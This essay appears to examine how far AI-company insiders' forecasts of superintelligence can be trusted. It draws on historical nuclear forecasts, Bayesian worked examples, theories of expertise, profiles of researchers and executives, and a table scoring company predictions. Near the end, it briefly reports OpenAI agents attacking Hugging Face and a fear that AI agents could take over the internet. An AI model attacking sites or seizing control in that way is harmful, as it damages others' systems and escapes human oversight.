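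As the analysts studied the matter further, their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* included excellent inside information, that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The analysts repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, they did so again more than three weeks after the explosion, three days before President Truman announced it.

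Secrets did not simply make people worse forecasters. The physicists were right partly by luck. They thought mainly about the physics, which Soviet scientists were bound to solve, and ignored the industrial obstacles that Stalin then forced his country through. Vandenberg knew far less than they did and was wrong in the other direction. Gordin also notes that "five years" became a habitual answer, which people gave in 1945 and were still giving in 1947, often without making clear whether they meant a first test or a stockpile.

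The comparison is also limited because Groves and the CIA were insiders to the technology but outsiders to the project they were forecasting. An employee of one AI company is in a similar position when predicting what a rival will do. American officials did better when they had more direct evidence. In 1964, they announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it happened.

### How much famous cases can prove

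People remember these forecasts because they failed and the failures make good stories. They rarely quote the engineers who correctly said in 1901 that some other machine would not work. So a collection of famous mistakes can show how well-informed people go wrong, but not how often they do.

The cases here also over-represent mistaken pessimists, because a flight or an explosion proves a pessimist wrong on a particular day, while no single event refutes an optimist whose machine never arrives. Farmer and Lafond give an example of excessive optimism: for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They list shared information, herding and vested interest among the reasons why expert opinion can be biased. So the cases here are no reason to assume that AI insiders are too cautious, or that superintelligence will arrive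 sooner than they say.

### Knowing a date because you set it

Insiders often know what will happen because their organization has decided it, not because they are skilled at forecasting. An AI company's staff know next month's release date because the company chose it. According to a CNN passage in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026), nobody knows in advance who will win an election, but campaign staff and speechwriters know what a candidate is about to say.

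Prediction markets, where people bet on real events, have revealed this kind of knowledge. In February 2026 the market operator Kalshi announced that it had caught a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast. Fortune (2026) reported that he had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success. Hardly any forecaster is that accurate on questions that are still open. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years.

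OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or give details of the trades.

The analytics firm Unusual Whales searched Polymarket's public transaction records and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The positions were on events such as the launches of Sora and GPT-5. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting in November 2023 that Sam Altman would return as chief executive. Nobody has shown that OpenAI staff owned these accounts, and some may have belonged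 to outsiders who were lucky or had heard a rumour.

If the suspicions are right, the bets show that private information about AI companies is worth a lot of money over hours or days, but not that it is worth anything over years, because the bettors were wagering on decisions that somebody had already made. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets were a useful "signal". But ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that by June 2026 prediction markets were racing to curb insider trading.

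Even a decision is a good guide to what a company will do only until somebody changes it. An OpenAI employee who relied on the original schedule for the company's largest training run in 2026 would have predicted its timing wrongly, because the company put the run on hold.

Longer-term plans partly cause what they forecast. If a company tells its staff that it will have an automated researcher by a certain date, orders the chips and hires the people, it makes that date more likely. Competitors who believe the plan may also speed up. The forecast can then come true even if no one saw further ahead than the public. An outsider who read the plan and checked that the company could pay for it might have predicted the result just as well.

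The Manhattan Project built a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb by completely different processes, one of which cost about three times as much as the other, and finished the first bomb of each type within three days of each other. Ord attributes this to a strict timetable and a willingness to spend whatever it took. By then the physicists understood the basic principles, and money and labour could solve most of the remaining problems.

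Superintelligence may now need only engineering, as some people in the companies believe, or it may still need a discovery like fission. Planners can set a date for engineering work but not for a discovery. Even the Manhattan Project could not schedule every useful invention. Its engineers tried to separate uranium with centrifuges, but ran into practical trouble and gave up. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with minor changes and existing engineering. These machines were about 50 times as efficient as the methods on which the project had spent roughly half its budget.

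## When an insider's word is evidence

Some of what insiders privately know bears on the next few years, such as why the pace of progress has changed. Outsiders benefit from this knowledge only if insiders judge it well and say what they think. Outsiders can't check either directly, but they can ask how likely an insider would be to say the same thing if it were false.

### What one statement is worth

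Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and an AI company employee then tells him that it will. If superintelligence really is that close, she would say so with probability 0.9. If it isn't, she would still say so with probability 0.7, because she joined the company expecting it, owns shares and spends her days with people who agree with her. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the listener's new probability:

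(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%

Her statement changes his estimate by four points. She may be clever, honest and well informed, but she would probably have said the same thing anyway.

Now suppose that she would lose something by speaking out, such as her job. That makes her less likely to speak whether or not superintelligence is close, say with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. If she speaks anyway, the listener's probability rises to 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43%. Her statement is stronger evidence here because she is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. When she had nothing to lose, she was only about 1.3 times as likely.

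By the same arithmetic, an insider's doubts are valuable evidence. If the employee always says either "soon" or "not soon", she says "not soon" with probability 0.1 when superintelligence is close and 0.3 when it isn't. Hearing "not soon" from her would lower the listener's probability from 20% to about 8%, a change about three times as large as the one her enthusiasm produced.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate the dispute about insiders. People disagree about how often employees would say "soon" if it were false, while hardly anyone doubts that they would say it if it were true.

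### Why she might say it anyway

People who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to join a company trying to build it. Suppose they make up 20% of machine-learning researchers and are eight times as likely as the rest to take such a job. They would make up two thirds of the company's research staff before any of them had read an internal document. An outsider would therefore learn very little from a survey that found most of the staff expecting AGI soon.

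This selection effect explains what people believe when they arrive, but not why they change their minds later. It therefore helps to ask an employee what she expected before she joined. If she arrived expecting 2045 and now expects 2029, something has changed her mind since, though it may only have been her colleagues' opinions. Selection also affects outsiders. A researcher who thinks AGI is generations away has less reason to leave a university for an AI company, so academics' doubts partly reflect who stayed.

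The more familiar objection is that employees own shares, which are worth more if investors believe the company is about to build something extraordinary. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap could have arisen without anyone lying, since companies may have sponsored research mainly on their more promising drugs, or their researchers may have read ambiguous results generously.

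But it is not obvious which statements an AI company's interests favour. Saying that superintelligence is close may attract investors, while saying that it may kill everyone invites regulation and lawsuits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If so, their public statements are too mild. METR also judged that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, as KSL reported.

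Financial interest also can't explain why people with no shares hold the same view. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), himself sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that some pioneers of the field and some people with impressive forecasting records take the idea seriously.

Williams also describes how the agreement could arise for reasons other than money. Many people who work on AI and AI safety, or who belong to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, have come to believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly afterwards. These people read the same blogs and go to the same parties. If they picked up these beliefs from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached them independently.

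Goldman proves this with Bayes' theorem. When a second person agrees with a first, the listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by a further ratio. This ratio is the probability that the second person would agree if the claim is true, divided by the probability that she would agree if it is false, with both probabilities taking into account what the first person said. If she is equally likely to agree either way, the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence. This can be so even if she isn't a blind follower and agrees with the first person only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

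Suppose ten employees of one company all say "soon", and the listener starts again from 20%. The first employee has the same probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.7. The listener's new estimate depends on how the other nine formed their views.

| How the other nine formed their views | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|
| They repeat what the first one thinks | 24% |
| They mostly go along with colleagues, agreeing with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.90 if it is false | 34% |
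| Each judges separately, with the same probabilities as the first | 76% |

Staff at one company are probably near the middle row. They see the same results, hear the same talks from management and discuss the subject at lunch. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The petition is good evidence that worry about automated AI development is common inside the companies, but much weaker evidence that the worry is right, because signing a text that colleagues have already signed takes little independent judgement.

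Agreement can also come from shared evidence, and then it deserves more respect. In the winter of 2024–25 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all became more confident that AGI was near. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind changed his estimate from as soon as ten years to probably three to five. They had just seen reinforcement learning produce much better reasoning models, so the shift may have been more than a fashion spreading among executives. Goldman would count a second person's agreement as further evidence if that person hears the first one's reasons, looks hard for objections and finds none that hold up. But if three people respond to a single result and it turns out to be misleading, they will all be wrong.

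### The curriculum project

The remaining objection concerns insiders' judgement. People who work on a project tend to forecast from its details, such as the plan, the team and the progress so far. Psychologists call this the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and forecasting from how long similar projects took. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argue that the inside view produces forecasts that are too optimistic. Their best-known example is a mistake Kahneman himself made.

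In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long they would need to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had needed less than seven years or more than ten. He also judged this team to be slightly below average in resources and potential.

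The quickest of those teams had taken nearly three times as long as the most pessimistic guess in the room. The team discussed this for a few minutes, carried on, and finished eight years later.

The expert, whom Kahneman calls Seymour, had given an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman says in McKinsey Quarterly that until he asked, Seymour hadn't connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one. Similarly, an AI company employee may know how many of her company's last ten internal milestones were met on time, but not think of this when she predicts what AI will be able to do in 2029. An outsider might learn more by asking her about those milestones than by asking for a forecast.

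Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this kind of mistake. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from psychological research that experts are vulnerable to largely the same cognitive biases as novices.

The lesson is hard to apply to superintelligence because there are no earlier cases to remember, as Seymour could remember other curriculum teams. Someone who takes the outside view has to choose what to compare it with. Superintelligence looks far off when compared with grand promises in the history of technology, and much closer when compared with the recent record of AI benchmarks. Both comparisons are outside views, and insiders often rely on the second. Aschenbrenner, for instance, extended public trends and made little use of what he had seen at OpenAI. The objection to inside views therefore applies better to an employee who says the company has a plan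 that is going well than to one who says a trend has held steady for six years.

### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), argues that the people surest of a technology are one step away from those who make it. MacKenzie, who had earlier studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, drew a curve of uncertainty against distance from the making of the technology. The makers are fairly uncertain because they know about the failed tests and the judgement calls. Uncertainty is lowest, forming the trough, among people who are committed to the technology and use or manage it but didn't build it. It is highest among people further out who distrust the technology or are committed to a rival one.

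In an AI company, the makers include the researchers who train the models and those who test what goes on inside them. Many talk as MacKenzie would expect. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei, who was a researcher before he ran Anthropic, admits that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The trough probably includes salespeople, investors, founders of start-ups that build on the models and some of the companies' own managers. They see finished models and impressive scores, but not the discarded training runs. A person's place can also change with the subject. A specialist in pretraining is a maker when she talks about pretraining, but closer to a committed user when she talks about another team's reinforcement learning.

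So a very confident date from someone in the trough deserves suspicion, even if that person works at a famous company. But the curve describes how sure people are, not how often they are right. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes less able than some users to see the flaws in their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, since scientists at many places contributed to the models. Separating them is even harder in AI, where researchers use the models all day to write the code for the next ones.

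People can be uncertain about how a system works without being uncertain about when a better one will arrive. A researcher may have no idea whether she can control a superintelligence and still be quite sure that she will have to try by 2029. The makers MacKenzie described doubted whether their technology would do what it was supposed to do. In AI, that doubt often makes people more alarmed, and they may then sound more certain about dates than their knowledge allows.

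### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman's article is about how a novice can decide between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks a novice can do somewhat better, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by people who can judge their expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

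An expert's argument often rests on premises that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. He can still watch how the experts argue. If one of them answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a smooth manner may only show practice at debating. An AI company employee's argument is even harder to judge, because her best premises may be secret. A sceptic can't rebut "If you had seen what I've seen", so the listener has no debate to watch. The employee may be telling the truth, but the listener has to treat her statement as bare testimony and give it perhaps the four points of the first example.

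Agreement is the strongest evidence when it comes from people who reached their views in different ways. If an Anthropic employee forecasts when superintelligence will arrive, a colleague's agreement adds little. An OpenAI employee's agreement adds more, since she has seen different experiments, and that of an evaluator who has examined several companies and sells no models probably adds still more. An economist who distrusts the industry but estimates a similar date from data on chips and electricity might add the most. Goldman warns against simply counting how many people agree. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

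People usually judge an insider's expertise by her credentials. A research job at a leading AI company is good evidence that she can train models, because people who know how to do that have tested her, but it is little evidence that she can predict the 2030s, which the company did not test. More prestigious credentials have the same limit. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, yet Hinton and Bengio have warned for years that AI may soon surpass people, while LeCun has dismissed much of the alarm.

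Goldman thinks a novice may favour an unbiased expert over a biased one if he has no other evidence. He will seldom find an unbiased expert on AI. The employee owns shares, and the critic who disagrees with her may have a book, a newsletter or a rival company to promote. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because it is harder for an outsider to see. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves, and then even a colleague who honestly confirms their claims repeats the exaggeration.

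An expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust her. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, only an astronomer could tell whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. If someone keeps making predictions that only experts could assess at the time, and everyone can later see that they came true, a novice has good reason to trust her next one. Few employees have such a record, but one who wants people to believe her about 2029 could start by publishing dated predictions for the coming year. Predictions about her company's product launches would not count, since the company sets those dates.

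Using these tests also takes some knowledge. A person who knows nothing about AI may not recognise a good rebuttal, or see that two experts trained in the same group. The tests still rule out some common mistakes, such as treating a hundred signatures as a hundred separate reasons.

### What a sacrifice proves

Resignations get a lot of attention because the person resigning gives something up. That sacrifice shows that she means what she says, but not that she has judged the evidence well. In the opening example, a statement that required a sacrifice raised the listener's probability to 43%, but this depended on the assumption that the employee would seldom make the sacrifice if superintelligence were far away. A sincere person who is mistaken would make it just as readily as one who is right. If she would resign with probability 0.6 when superintelligence is close and 0.5 when it isn't,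 her resignation raises the listener's probability from 20% to only 23%.

It also matters how the listener came to hear of her. If an AI company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.5% chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year even when superintelligence is nowhere near, the chance that at least one does so that year is above 99%. News that *somebody* has resigned is therefore almost no evidence about superintelligence. The 43% applies to a particular person the listener had in mind beforehand. If he had nobody in mind, he would have to look at how many employees resign this way and whether the number is growing.

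#### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his.

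A sincere wish to speak freely seems a much better explanation than self-interest for his willingness to give up most of what he owned. He has since become one of the best-known forecasters of early superintelligence, and that reputation is valuable. But he could not count on it in 2024, when the loss looked immediate.

His sacrifice is weaker evidence about dates, though. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a detailed scenario of AI's progress up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. He therefore expected rapid progress before he had any inside access. What he learned at the company seems to have changed his opinion of it more than his general picture of the technology. Someone who trusts his forecasts should do so mainly because of the 2021 scenario.

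#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

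He still owns shares in OpenAI, and his post got more than 115 million views, so a cynic could question his motives. But if he wanted those shares to rise, he would hardly accuse OpenAI of irresponsibility and call for a slower race. He also told Mills that Anthropic was sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that he had not seen it compromise on safety, which someone inventing a scandal would have left out.

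Coxon is an especially useful witness to what other insiders think because he was in a position to hear them say it. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger kept his job, but Anthropic was about to sell shares and would probably have preferred that he not say this.

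So researchers' fear, at least, is hard to dismiss as a marketing trick. But neither statement is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If Hubinger thinks that only an extremely capable AI could kill everyone, his figure implies that he sees at least a 10% chance of such an AI within ten years, but that chance could be 15% or 95%. The two men also worked for the same company, and Hubinger was replying to Coxon, so their agreement should count for less than two independent warnings.

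#### Dario Amodei

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes interpretations of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy ahead of the share offering to a sincere proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough.

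The first reason to think Amodei was sincere is that he took a risk. Anthropic's underwriters might have lowered the valuation or postponed the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, and a chief executive who cared only about the share price could have waited until the sale was over. He had also been giving similar warnings for years. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has kept warning about AI even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the regulated company).

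The self-interested reading is that a slowdown would be good business for whichever company is ahead. *Skrita igra velikih*, an article in the Slovenian men's magazine Moški svet, argues that expensive chips would keep their value for longer and that the price war would ease because cheaper rivals could not release comparable models. It compares the idea with 1938, when American airlines lobbied for a strict regulator in the name of safety, and the regulator then kept out cheaper competitors for forty years. The magazine is not an authority on AI, but the economic argument doesn't depend on its expertise. Quartz had already read Amodei's essay of January 2026 partly as a "positioning statement".

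The promises in the Anthropic CEO's essay are more informative than its recommendations. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to let outside evaluators in. Slowing down depended on other companies and on governments. Meanwhile, Anthropic was developing its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. This is defensible, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But it means that Anthropic gave up much less by publishing the essay than it would have by pausing.

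Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. They run rival companies with separate data, but both would benefit from a less expensive race, so they are not fully independent witnesses. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips used in the race, disagreed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice that week: "Run as fast as you can." All of these men said what one would expect given their companies' interests, so a listener who already knew those interests should barely change his mind about the date.

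One of Amodei's claims could count for more later. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. The agents he had in mind would behave as badly as the OpenAI agents that attacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face, but would be more capable. By September 2027 anyone will be able to see whether this has happened. If it hasn't, he can reply that he only said it *could*, so the prediction adds little to his track record.

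#### Yann LeCun

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and he argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He thought a machine would need to learn how the physical world works, and that text alone could not teach it this. Meta was spending billions of dollars on language models at the time, so his opinion was awkward for the company and did not help the value of his own shares. It therefore deserved some of the extra weight that belongs to an insider who says superintelligence is not coming soon.

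He then left to start a company that builds AI by a different method. His opinion hasn't changed, but it now helps him raise money, because investors have little reason to back an alternative if language models are about to become superintelligent. In MacKenzie's terms, he has moved from near the makers to the far side of the trough, among people committed to a rival technology. He is almost certainly sincere, since he held the view before he had a financial reason to.

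His judgement is more open to question. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but within a year GPT-4 could answer this correctly. That is one bad prediction about one ability, and he may still be right that language models lack something important. But the employee in the opening example, whose "not soon" cut the probability to 8%, owned shares in the technology she doubted. A listener can no longer treat his doubts the same way, because his company now competes with the technology he doubts.

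## How insiders' and outsiders' AI forecasts have turned out

LeCun's claim about the object on the table is easy to quote because it was clear and soon proved wrong. Someone could easily collect enough similar misses to make either AI company insiders or outsiders look like hopeless forecasters. A fair comparison needs predictions chosen without regard to how they turned out and scored consistently.

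### Scoring one prediction

Amodei's March 2025 prediction about AI coding shows how much work it takes to check a forecast. He said in an interview that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published a little over seven months later, tries to determine whether the first part came true.

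Amodei said "may" only about the second part of the prediction. People who repeat it often drop the word and so present a possibility as a forecast.

Whether a forecast looks right can also depend on how its terms are defined. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research charitably assumed he meant Anthropic's, since the prediction looks much worse for the software industry as a whole. It counted code that staff merge into a shared codebase and left out what models produce during their own training. By that measure, AI was writing roughly half of Anthropic's code in October 2025, and only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts would probably put the share closer to 90% than to 50%.

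Amodei gave no probability either. Redwood Research read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which might mean a 65% chance of success within six months. Two common rules score such a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is based on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it twice as much probability as a rival scores one bit better.

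| Forecaster | Chance of 90% within six months | Brier score | Probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as Redwood Research reads him | 65% | 0.42 | 35% |
| An invented sceptic | 25% | 0.06 | 75% |

The sceptic wins by a modest log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits. In the Redwood Research post, the writer, who had doubted the prediction, estimates that he would have won by a little over one bit. A calibrated forecaster who says 65% is wrong about one time in three, so one miss isn't enough to show that Amodei was overconfident.

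Amodei's claims about the present are more worrying. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams". An Anthropic employee had told people at a conference that the 90% figure was right for the company. Redwood Research, which had also talked privately to Anthropic staff, judged this plainly false. Both claims erred in Anthropic's favor about a number the company could have looked up.

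### Simon and the early record

Herbert Simon, who made the best-known early predictions about AI, was as much of an insider as anyone at the time. He, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. In a 1957 lecture, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also expected computers to write music that critics would value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

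IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's lecture. The predicted theorem took about as long, if the Robbins conjecture counts, a problem in algebra that a program settled in 1996. His predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge, because he didn't say which critics he meant or who would count the theories. In 1965 he went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they couldn't by 1985 and still can't.

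Simon was right that computers would one day play championship chess and prove new theorems, which many people of his time doubted. He also had real private evidence, having watched a program begin to prove theorems, but it was of very little use for estimating how long the remaining progress would take.

Simon's wrong forecast is well known, but a correct one from the early 1970s is rarely quoted. The British researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists, and most of them correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

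Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to look at the whole published record. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. To make these 95 comparable, Armstrong used a crude method that reduced each to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the middle answer from a group. If a forecaster had dated only a superintelligence or a partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

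The predicted dates varied widely, and two predictions were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, as only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

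Their most striking conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, comes from a misread spreadsheet. In their analysis, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the two groups' answers looked almost identical overall. The conclusion would be strong evidence against insiders if it were true.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* describes the mistake. The published data has no column that separates experts from non-experts, but it has one that records how each prediction was argued, and exactly 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority" there. An AI researcher who built a model to support his date would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding rests on an error.

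Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Forecasters | Put AI 10 to 25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The people trying to build general AI expected it soonest, and other AI researchers were noticeably more cautious. The selection effect that shapes AI companies' staffs could produce this pattern even if the builders had no private knowledge. Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

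AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies another bias towards early dates, since optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still treats such predictions as potentially fairly informative. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later studied five famous predictions closely, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

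By 2012, fifteen of the 95 predicted dates for human-level AI had passed, and all fifteen predictions had failed. Until someone builds human-level AI, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, however good or bad the forecasters are. A prediction of 2060 can't fail before then unless AI arrives early.

### What the companies have predicted since 2024

Company leaders have made many predictions with specific dates in the past three years. The table leaves out product launches because companies schedule those themselves. It isn't a random sample, since journalists repeat bold predictions more often than dull ones.

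| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | AI beats everyone at some tasks and not at others | Resolved: missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | None given | No agreed test | Unclear |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Heavy use in coding came mostly in 2026 | Partly met |
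| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI probably three to five years away | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due | Pending |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Anthropic passed 90% in 2026; much of the industry has not | Resolved: missed, later met at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Unclear, because of "may" |
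| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Some of the required abilities are present | Pending |
| Altman, October 2025 | Intern-level AI research assistant plausible | September 2026 | OpenAI announced it on 6 September | Resolved: met by OpenAI's definition |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" plausible | March 2028 | Not yet due | Pending |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, perhaps in 2026 and no later than 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Pending |
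| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Claude's code strictly better than its engineers' "within the year" | End of 2026 or mid-2027 | Roughly equal when Anthropic wrote this | Pending |

#### The share of code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that in September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which might be a single line or a whole set of changes.

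If the two measures are roughly comparable, Anthropic probably crossed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, three to four times as long as the median timeline Redwood Research inferred from his words. In October 2025, Redwood Research itself guessed 9 to 15 months. For the whole industry, the prediction still hasn't come true. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists figures of 75% at Google, 60% at Airbnb and 20% to 30% for some of Microsoft's code, though the companies don't all count the same thing.

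Even so, Amodei was closer to the truth than anyone who dismissed his forecast in March 2025 and expected AI's share of Anthropic's code to stay below half for years.

The milestone turned out to mean less than it seemed to in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. For the following quarter, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a figure of more than 45 times. But Anthropic's August risk report estimated that its research had probably become less than twice as fast.

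#### Powerful AI by early 2027

A more important prediction can be checked within months. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote on its website that it expected that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In its accompanying submission to the White House, it wrote only that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. On the website, Anthropic credited the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. If no such systems have emerged by the summer of 2027, the website's forecast will have been wrong, but the other two will not, because they gave only the earliest possible dates.

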